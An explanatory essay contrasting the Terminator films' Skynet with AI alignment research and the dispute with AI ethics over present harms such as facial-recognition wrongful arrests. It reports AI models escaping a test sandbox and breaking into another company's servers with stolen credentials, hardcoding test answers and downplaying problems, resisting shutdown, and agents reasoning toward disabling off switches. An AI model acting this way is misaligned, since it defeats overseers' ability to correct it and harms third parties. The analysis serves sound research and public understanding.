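# The Terminator image and the dispute over AI alignment and present harms

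## The film, the research field and the dispute

The Terminator image depicts dangerous artificial intelligence as a conscious, hostile machine that attacks people with robots or nuclear weapons. It comes from the American science fiction films that James Cameron began in 1984, especially from Skynet, the military computer that tries to exterminate humanity in them. Journalists and officials often use the image when they talk about real AI, and many people who work on AI wish they would stop. Some of these critics think it caricatures a serious technical worry, while others think the worry itself draws attention away from people whom AI systems already hurt. Public debate often treats these separate complaints as one.

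### The plot

In *The Terminator* (1984), nearly everything the audience learns about Skynet comes from Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029. Cyberdyne Systems built a network of defence computers for the American military, which connected them to everything and trusted them to run it all. The system became intelligent, came to see all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond: extermination". After the nuclear war that followed, Skynet hunted the survivors with machines, including Terminators, which have a metal skeleton under living tissue and can pass for human. As it loses the war, Skynet sends a Terminator back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, the future leader of the human resistance.

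*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the highest-grossing film of its year, supplies the missing steps. Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers. Stealth bombers fitted with its equipment fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence decisions from humans. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. The Associated Press put the death toll at three billion in an article that WTOP carried in July 2026.

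Two other parts of the second film tend to be missing from the popular image. Miles Dyson, the engineer whose microprocessor makes Skynet possible, means no harm and does not know where his work will lead. Once he learns, he helps destroy it and dies doing so. John's protector is itself a Terminator, the same model as the killer in the first film. The resistance has reprogrammed it, and it obeys John's orders, including his order not to kill people.

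### Alignment, misalignment and existential risk

Alignment is the research problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. Neither term implies that the system is conscious or malicious.

Developers can seldom write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it a measurable goal, such as a high score, and hope that pursuing it will produce the result they had in mind. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, published a well-known example in which a program learning a boat-racing game earned more points by circling through the same targets than it could by finishing the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that helped to establish the field, worried about the same mismatch in much more capable systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025)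 quotes MIRI's explanation that a system whose objectives fail to capture our real ones will probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want".

Most of this literature uses "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Definitions vary slightly, and one that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite, from David Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, includes the permanent disempowerment of the human species, so an outcome could qualify even if nobody died. Researchers use "catastrophic risk" more broadly, for any harm on a very large scale, including harms that humanity might well recover from, such as terrorism with AI-designed pathogens.

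A reader can accept that the boat program was misaligned and still reject all the further premises needed to infer a danger of this size. Those premises are that systems will become able to pursue long-term goals without supervision, that those goals will conflict with human welfare, and that people will lose the ability to correct the systems. Part of the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate goals, such as gaining resources.

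### Present harms, and one case

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, including discriminatory decisions, wrongful arrests, deepfake abuse, fraud, surveillance and loss of work. Researchers who classify the harms of text and image generators also list false information, leaks of personal data, over-reliance by users and the energy used in training.

Face recognition is a clear example. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after relying on an incorrect result from the technology. The software had flagged his driving-licence photograph as a likely match for a man in a watch shop's security video. CBS News' *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the city agreed to pay him and to change how its police use such software.

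In other cases, the machine's contribution is more open to dispute. Sottile (2026), in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, reported for CNN that Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. West Fargo police had run the image from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs from the internet, and passed the result to police in neighbouring Fargo. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent in the surveillance photographs. Lipps's lawyer eventually found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time. Fargo's police chief admitted errors but said his officers had also taken steps independent of AI, and the department could not say whether a probation matter or a fight over extradition had lengthened her time in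 a Tennessee jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges but can bring them again. Lipps has since sued the city and a detective. Her complaint, summarised in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that the detective sought a warrant based on the match without corroborating it.

CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, put the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years at over a dozen. This counts only known cases, so the true figure is presumably higher. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge in Kentucky refused in November 2026 to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a facial recognition match, and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based solely on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI.

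The software in these cases can hardly be called misaligned. It compared pictures and returned a likeness, as it was built to do, but the likeness was wrong, and police officers treated a lead as an identification. Much present harm arises in a similar way, and a perfect solution to alignment would leave a good part of it in place. But misalignment can also cause present harm. In July 2026, according to an Associated Press article on WTOP, an OpenAI model under test got out of its closed environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, which its developers had not anticipated. "Misalignment" and "future risk" therefore mean different things, although people on both sides of the dispute use them interchangeably.

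### Two research communities

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with failures of advanced systems, including loss of control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to two writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have such good or bad consequences that people must work on aligning it before anyone builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, holds that any such machine built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and effort, gave the subject much of its moral urgency.

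*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, turned these concerns into an engineering agenda. It contains five problems:

- side effects, where a system damages things its objective leaves out;
- reward hacking, where it earns the measured reward without doing the job;
- oversight of work too extensive or difficult for people to check;
- exploration, where a system has to try new actions without doing harm;
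- reliable behaviour in conditions that differ from those of training.

The paper was about accidents in badly designed real-world systems, and none of its five problems requires a superintelligence. Someone who knows the field only through Bostrom and Yudkowsky will underestimate how much of its daily work deals with problems like these.

The AI ethics community focuses mainly on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. Roytburg and Miller trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher typically suspects a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the data, the institutions and the history of unequal treatment that the system reproduces. The remedies ethics researchers propose therefore go beyond technical correction to include regulation, legal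 responsibility and a say in the design for the people a system affects.

Both communities say "alignment" because both want AI to accord with human values, but that phrase doesn't specify whose values. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice. A face-recognition system could always do exactly what a police department wants, and an ethics researcher could still object that nobody asked the people whose photographs it searches. That system is aligned if alignment means fidelity to what designers or users intend, but it may not be on the broader reading. Johnson (2026) notes in *Measuring the Machine* that alignment sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as a branch of either of the other two.

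Johnson thinks the dispute stems from what each side accepts as knowledge. In her account, safety researchers mostly treat a model as a device with inputs and outputs whose performance they can score, while ethics researchers treat it as part of a social world that gives its outputs meaning. Her description of safety researchers fits those who write tests for models fairly well, but it fits Bostrom less well because his case rests on philosophical argument about machines that nobody could yet score.

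The name "AI safety" is also in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They show that prominent researchers and organisations reserve it for catastrophes from future systems. They see a drawback in this narrow usage, because the boundaries of a field influence who gets funding and whom governments consult. Their definition would include much of AI ethics, though they acknowledge that it would not include all of it. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice a victim is owed, are not only about preventing harm. At present, AI safety and AI ethics researchers also seldom write papers together.

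### The open letters of 2023

The disagreement was already years old when it became a public quarrel in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They raised concerns about propaganda and job automation as well as nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, so the letter was not only about AI takeover.

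The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots" because it described such models as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that talk of powerful digital minds obscured harms that people and companies were already causing. These harms were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of large amounts of synthetic media and the concentration of power in few hands. They wanted rules that would force companies to disclose what they build and hold them accountable for it. Gebru had particular standing to speak about present harms because she and Joy Buolamwini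 had published an influential audit of commercial face-analysis software in 2018.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement was so short, people who agreed on little else could sign it. It also did not explain how extinction would happen, so readers had to supply their own explanation, and Skynet was the one most of them already knew.

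Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the proposed moratorium as a sign that the two communities share a critique of unrestrained AI development. The reply of 31 March only partly supports this reading, because it favoured restraint on the companies but rejected the letter's central reasons for it.

### Three claims

The critics' case against the Terminator image contains three claims.

- **Accuracy:** the image misstates what alignment researchers argue.
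- **Distraction:** talk of machine takeover displaces concern about present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe the usual form of this argument, in which attention to unlikely but enormous dangers uses up talent, money and public interest that would otherwise go to people who suffer now, many of them from marginalised groups. In its general form, that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms, it is the distraction hypothesis.
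- **Priority:** present harms should come first.

The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the accuracy claim by comparing the films with the research. The distraction hypothesis is about cause and effect, so testing it requires experiments, surveys, news archives and budgets. The priority claim depends partly on how likely and how treatable the various harms are, but settling it also requires a judgement about what people owe to those alive today and to those who might live later.

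Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Skynet could be a hopeless guide to misalignment and still do no harm to victims of wrongful arrest, because the public may be able to worry about two things at once. The film could also be a fair summary of the technical argument and still push those victims out of the news. Even then, the shift of attention might be justified if the chance of losing control of AI is high enough, in which case the distraction hypothesis would be true but the priority claim false. Someone who thinks the extinction warnings have diverted no money or attention can still want legislators to deal with face recognition first, arguing that the harm is certain and the remedies are known.

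## What alignment researchers argue and what the films show

Whether the Terminator image is accurate depends on what alignment researchers claim. They usually argue that people find it hard to specify the objective they have in mind, that a system can become very capable without acquiring a better objective, and that nearly any objective gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on. Critics have disputed each step, most often the last, and some of their objections are sound.

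### From a bad objective to a disabled switch

The boat-racing program that circled for points is one of many systems that scored well on what their designers measured without doing what they intended. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. The designers of another system wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it turned the red brick on end instead. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

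The problem in these simple programs persists in more advanced ones. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the expected answers to a test into their code, train on the questions meant to test them and play down problems in their work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes this mainly to training that grades hard-to-check work inaccurately, so that apparent success is rewarded as much as real success.

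According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns only what is possible. A very capable system might well have good goals, but its capability alone doesn't guarantee them.

Instrumental convergence is the step in the argument that leads from odd goals to danger. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a robot indifferent to its own survival must still avoid destruction if destruction would stop it from achieving its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Bostrom generalised Omohundro's argument in 2012, arguing that agents with a wide range of final goals would benefit from preserving themselves, protecting their goals from change, becoming smarter, improving their technology and acquiring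 more resources.

An invented example shows that the argument requires few assumptions. An agent earns one point for each day it works, over 100 days, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off after day 10. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 points. If it spends two of its first ten days disabling the switch, it works on the other 98 days and earns 98 points. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

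This calculation doesn't involve hatred, fear or consciousness. The answer would be the same whether the points stood for cups of coffee or cured patients.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the score is fixed and counts only days worked. The owner's reasons for pressing the switch don't affect the score, so for the agent a shutdown is no different from a power cut. If the agent lost 20 points for tampering with the switch, disabling it would yield 78 points and the agent would leave it alone. It would also leave the switch alone if the possible shutdown came after day 95, because few working days would remain and leaving it alone would be worth 99 points. The same is true if the agent put the chance of a shutdown below about 2 per cent. But a more capable agent might need two minutes instead of two days to disable the switch, and then even a very small chance of a shutdown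 would be enough reason to do so.

### An agent that is unsure of its objective

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent knows what it should maximise. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it proceed or press the off switch. The robot tries to maximise value for the human but is uncertain what the human values. A rational human presses the switch only if the plan would do harm, so the robot can learn from the press that its plan was harmful.

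The invented agent behaves differently under these conditions. Suppose its score now measures the benefit to its owner, and there is a 20 per cent chance that from day 11 its work will do harm, losing one point a day. The owner can tell whether the work is harmful and will press the switch only if it is. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 82 points. Disabling it is now worth 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × (8 − 90) = 62, because in the harmful case the agent does eight days of useful work and then 90 days of damage. The agent therefore scores 20 points more on average by leaving the switch alone, even though a shutdown is as likely as before.

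Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human is rational, the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. The gain is the smaller of two amounts: the probability that the plan is good times the benefit expected if it is, and the probability that it is bad times the harm expected if it is. For the invented agent these are 0.8 × 90 = 72 and 0.2 × 90 = 18, so deferring gains it 18 points. The other two points come from the two days saved.

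The proof depends heavily on the human being rational. If the owner pressed the switch at random 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the work was harmful, leaving the switch alone would be worth about 53 points and disabling it would still be worth 62. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, would not want a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler it was taking to preschool alone. A robot that is completely certain of the human's preferences will wait only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so much that it is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts the model on the grounds that an earlier reformulation left out how the robot learns human preferences.

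So a machine can have a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure of its objective and trusts the person at the switch. A machine that is wrongly certain of its objective, or that underrates that person's judgement, would still disable the switch.

### Does Skynet hate people?

People who work on AI risk often complain that Skynet hates humanity, which they say no real system would. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in March 2021 that stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. In a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious AI a cartoon. His guest, Eliezer Yudkowsky, agreed and complained about journalists who illustrate every article on the topic with a picture of the Terminator. The pseudonymous writer skluug collected these remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum to disagree with them, and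 the films' dialogue supports skluug's view.

Reese says Skynet saw humans as a threat and never mentions hatred. In the second film, Skynet attacks only after its operators try to shut it down. In both accounts, it acts to protect itself. skluug suspects that the critics are remembering *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

The two films give slightly different accounts of why Skynet attacks humans, as Matthew Yglesias points out in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. In the 1984 film, Skynet decides on its own that everyone is a threat. Yglesias reads this as the machine applying an instruction to eliminate threats far more widely than anyone intended, which would make it a case of a badly specified objective. In the 1991 film, humans really are a threat because they have decided to shut Skynet down. It resists because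 it can't achieve its goals if it is shut down, which makes it very nearly the same as the agent with the off switch.

The films very nearly show what alignment researchers argue, but skluug and Yglesias both add something to the script. Instrumental convergence requires a further goal that survival serves. Neither explanation in the films names one, so Skynet may simply value its own survival. Extermination also goes beyond the calculation, since the invented agent has no reason to do more once the switch is disabled. Killing everyone makes sense only if people would try to shut it down by other means and killing them is the best way to prevent that.

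AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, attributes the field's dislike of the comparison to the popular memory of Skynet as malicious, when "amoral" would be more accurate. That seems right, since the complaint about hatred is a fair criticism of the Terminator image but not of the films it comes from.

### The other features

| Feature | The films | The alignment argument |
|---|---|---|
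| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware shortly before the war | The system has to plan, but it need not be conscious |
| Robot bodies | Metal killers in human form hunt the survivors | The system could act through anything it controls |
| Speed | 25 days pass between switching on and nuclear war | Researchers disagree, with scenarios from sudden takeover to slow decline |
| The fight | The human resistance is winning by 2029 | People would have little chance against a far more capable system |
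| Human intent | The military wants defence and nobody intends extermination | Designers want something useful and get something else |

Consciousness is the clearest mismatch between the films and the researchers' arguments, although the gap is smaller than it looks. To disable its off switch, an agent has to represent that the switch exists and that pressing it would end the agent's work. This is a limited kind of self-awareness, which a program could have without any inner experience. Most viewers will take "self-aware" in the second film to mean more than that, because the film gives the exact time it happens, as if it were a birth.

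The robots are the part of the films that matters least to the alignment argument. Yglesias calls the question of whether AI can control a body a red herring, because the catastrophe in the films is the missile launch. It happens off screen, and a computer could plainly carry it out without a body. AISafety.info describes humanoid killers as unlikely anyway, because the human form is inefficient for killing.

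The films are too optimistic about the fight between humans and machines. They make little attempt to depict a superintelligence. Skynet builds soldiers, loses to human soldiers, and never does anything especially clever apart from the time travel. skluug attributes this to the plot, since there would be no film if the humans stood no chance, and concludes that it is more accurate to call the researchers' scenario worse than *The Terminator* than to call it unlike the film. That conclusion holds only if machines become vastly more capable than people, which is one of the premises in dispute.

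The films portray human intent more accurately than their reputation suggests. A well-known Vox article by Dylan Matthews, written to reject the comparison, wrongly described Skynet as a machine that humans built to slaughter people. *Terminator 3* (2003) reveals that the sabotage in the second film only delayed Skynet. Yglesias admires this because it places the problem among rival armed forces, none of which will stop developing such systems while the others continue. This element is among the most realistic in the series, but the popular image has almost entirely lost it.

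### A slower failure

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that AI failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise. He described two connected problems instead.

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but much less well for helping Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try vast numbers of strategies to improve whatever is measured. In the scenario Paul Christiano called "going out with a whimper", companies use it to raise profits, and police forces use it to reduce complaints and make citizens report feeling safer. At first, better figures reflect real improvements. Later, the systems raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and reduce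 complaints by suppressing them and hiding the police's failures. People notice and fix the measures, until the systems become too complicated for anyone to fix. Many people do get richer in the meantime, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The other problem is that training may produce systems that seek influence. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well, and a system that sought influence would try to score well in order to gain it. If designers then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed cooperative, they would favour the ones that were best at seeming so. These systems would be useful for years. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, people would reach a point where they could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and the systems would have no further reason to behave. Generals might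 give an order and find that nothing happened. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

He has continued to emphasize dependence. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

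The films' largest omission is software that meets its measured target but not the purpose behind it. Software that improves a police force's figures while citizens fare worse is close to what AI ethics researchers already study. This bears on the wider dispute because anyone who learns about alignment from Skynet will miss the part that most resembles AI ethics research.

Still, the contrast with Skynet can be overstated. Matthews took Christiano's "influence" to mean persuasion and described the result as creepier than the Terminator and quite different from it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, warned in a comment under the post that readers were concluding that no robot armies would seize control, although nothing in the scenarios excludes them. Christiano confirmed that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. He also wrote in *What failure looks like* that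 if AI progress were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the caricature.

### The case against fear

In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, published the best-known attack on this line of thought, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, they say, and AI systems have no such instinct because they did not go through natural selection. Even among animals, dominance does not follow intelligence closely. Female Asian elephants are clever and cooperative and have no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, which suggests to them that testosterone explains dominance better than intelligence does. They add that worry about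 the Terminator distracts from real risks such as weapons and lost jobs.

Zador and LeCun's point that AI has no instincts answers the fear of a machine with a drive for power. It doesn't address the agent that disables its off switch to achieve its goal, because that agent has no instincts either. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence provides the means to a goal and not the goal itself, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They find this reassuring because they expect people to choose the goals sensibly.

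Russell replied in a Facebook discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has no "hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions". Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

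Several of LeCun's answers amount to changing the numbers in the calculation. He argued that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, just as an agent on day 95 has almost none. Designers would also put safeguard terms into the objective, like the 20-point penalty for tampering, and would keep the ability to add more if the machine misbehaved. LeCun compared leaving such terms out to building a car without brakes. If all that failed, he thought even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine designed only to stop it would win, given similar computing power.

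Zador doubted that killing people would ever be a robot's best plan. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, while an all-powerful one could put a force field around its switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador's argument is a good reason to doubt that robots would exterminate people, but it gives no reason to doubt that people could lose control of them.

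Shutdown safeguards are harder to build than LeCun implied. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to write an objective term that would make an agent accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, their best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Researchers were still working on the problem ten years later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. The method succeeds in small grid-shaped test worlds, but the agents pass up rewards that they could collect only by running longer. A company might well reject the method for that reason. LeCun's plan to update the objective later also faces another problem on Bostrom's list, which is that an agent pursuing one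 objective has a reason to stop people from replacing it with a different one.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned to human values. Russell replied that companies do it all the time, and mentioned social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Each thought the example proved his case, Russell because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and LeCun because the company had noticed the mistake and corrected it, as people do with any new technology. Both descriptions are accurate, but the example can't settle their dispute because Facebook's software had no means of resisting the correction.

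Today's AI agents pursue tasks over many steps and change their approach when something blocks them, as the model that broke into Hugging Face's servers did in July 2026. LeCun's claim that essentially no AI system was autonomous is therefore out of date. His reason was that systems were trained in advance and then ran without regard to any objective.

Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suspected that the real difference was in how much risk they would tolerate, and that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving alignment while Russell would not. Alexander Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later reviewed the debate and thought that everyone should instead have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan for a system, or that training produces systems that seek it.

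### From an incentive to a catastrophe

Thorstad's critique in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* addresses that probability. He separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for existential risk depends on a much stronger claim than either of these, that agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently.

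This is a serious objection to Russell's version of the argument. He told an interviewer that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, and that a machine sent to fetch coffee would kill anyone who threatened it on the way. That follows if the machine has only one goal, but one that also gives enough weight to human life will give up the coffee rather than kill someone.

The dispute therefore depends on what a system learns in training besides its task, and Thorstad is more optimistic about this than his evidence allows. He discusses Russell's story of a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested the tumours it refused for good moral reasons. The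 exchange shows that a language model can recognise a perverse reading of an instruction, which the program with the bucket could not, but not how a model acts when cheating is rewarded. The systems that Redwood Research describes train on the test, though they can presumably recognise that nobody wants them to. Still, cheating in a test is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known case of misalignment comes close to that.

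In 2021, Turner and colleagues tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward, and cannot leave the shutdown state once it enters. They considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. At least as many shuffles favour moving to a state with more options as favour moving to one with fewer. Shutdown leaves the fewest options, so under most shuffles the best plan avoids it.

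Thorstad jokingly replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep in various ways and can never leave. The network now has more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most shuffles favour going there to count sheep. If nobody believes that real agents would do this, counting options is a poor guide to what they will do. He also doubts that the shuffles reveal much about any actual agent. A man who helps an old woman across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most shuffles of his values would favour one of the crimes. That doesn't make his decency a matter of luck, because his upbringing made those other values unlikely. The theorem can't settle whether training does as much for AI systems.

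In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad compares an AI agent to his dog, which prefers to eat what is in its mouth but, once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences will act on that evidence. Thorstad objects that the other side has not shown why an agent is likely to be indifferent to those preferences and ignore the evidence. He accepts that some current models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but he considers the evidence too limited to support predictions about catastrophe.

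*Instrumental divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, makes a related attack, concluding that randomly chosen desires would give an agent only a bias towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown reduces how much of it the agent achieves, which follows from the goal itself without any appeal to random desires. But it concedes that knowing an incentive exists is not enough to predict what an agent will do if nobody knows the incentive's size. The invented agent has a real incentive to avoid an early shutdown, but whether it acts on that incentive depends entirely on the other numbers.

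### Stories as a cause

A system might also fight its operators out of imitation, without hatred or calculation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a lot of science fiction about machines that resist being turned off, and a model could resist because the machines in those stories do. In that case, the films would be a small part of the cause of the behavior they depict.

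*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. The researchers generated 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until insulted, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on all the stories and tested it in ordinary conversations on matters such as medicine and home safety. The model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations when the simulated user turned rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 per cent of conversations. The effect grew when more of the stories contained harmful advice. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the same pattern, although it gave rude users some bad advice even without training on the stories with harmful advice.

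The models learned a character trait and applied it in situations the stories never covered. But the characters were all human, and the researchers trained the models on a concentrated set of stories after their main training. The result therefore doesn't show how a few films and novels affect a model when they are scattered among trillions of words.

The models copied helpful, polite characters more than sarcastic or dismissive ones, apparently because the polite characters resemble the assistant that companies train the models to be. They even copied characters from elite universities more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious ones. Credibility probably doesn't explain this, since Slocum and colleagues found in 2025, in a slightly different setting, that a source's credibility made no difference to how far a model adopted its beliefs. If the pattern extends to fictional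 machines, Skynet may be a weak influence because it is nothing like a helpful assistant. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew when they discuss disconnecting it, would be a worse influence because it is courteous.

Imitation would also need different remedies. Making a system less certain of its objective changes what it calculates, but might do little about a habit it picked up from fiction. In 2026, several groups studied a more direct approach by adding invented stories to the earlier stages of training to see whether they improved or harmed a model's behaviour. *Story Imprinting* suggests that such stories would work best if their well-behaved characters resembled the assistant.

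## How the film image enters news and official speech

A claim about misaligned AI usually passes through several people before the public hears it. A researcher explains it to a reporter, the reporter looks for something readers already know, and an editor adds a short headline and a picture. Each has a sensible reason to refer to a film, and they can badly distort the claim without meaning to.

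### From a calculation to a metal skull

An agent may disable its off switch because it would lose more points from a shutdown than from the tampering. Russell's line about fetching the coffee already leaves out the numbers that determine whether the agent does this. If a reporter then writes that AI could resist being switched off, the statement is true as far as it goes, but it omits the score, which was the agent's only reason to resist. A headline such as "The AI that refuses to die" suggests a different reason, that the machine wants to live. A picture of a metal skull above the headline makes the machine seem to have a body and a grudge. The resulting story leaves out the people who chose the score and could have chosen a better one.

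Headlines about AI risk can leave out how the harm would happen. In 2023, The Independent reported a product launch under the headline "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'". *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023), a study of British headlines, points out that the newspaper was quoting Musk but still selected his most dramatic word. Readers of the headline have to work out for themselves how the annihilation would happen.

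People who work in AI simplify too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, many of whom struggled to explain their work to outsiders. One told relatives "I just sell data". A data scientist let his family think of him as a software engineer because many of his uncles worked in software. Simplifying does little harm when the listener only wants to know what someone does at work, but it does more when it determines what people think the danger is.

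Reporters can use "Skynet" as shorthand, with little explanation, because so many people have seen films about AI. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people use computers, quotes a study in which participants gave their impressions of the term "AI". Most described watching science fiction films, and Skynet was one of their examples.

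Officials also use the film image. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", by which he meant weapons that could make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules, according to an Associated Press article on WTOP. The phrase links a question about what governments should permit to a film about a machine that governments can't stop.

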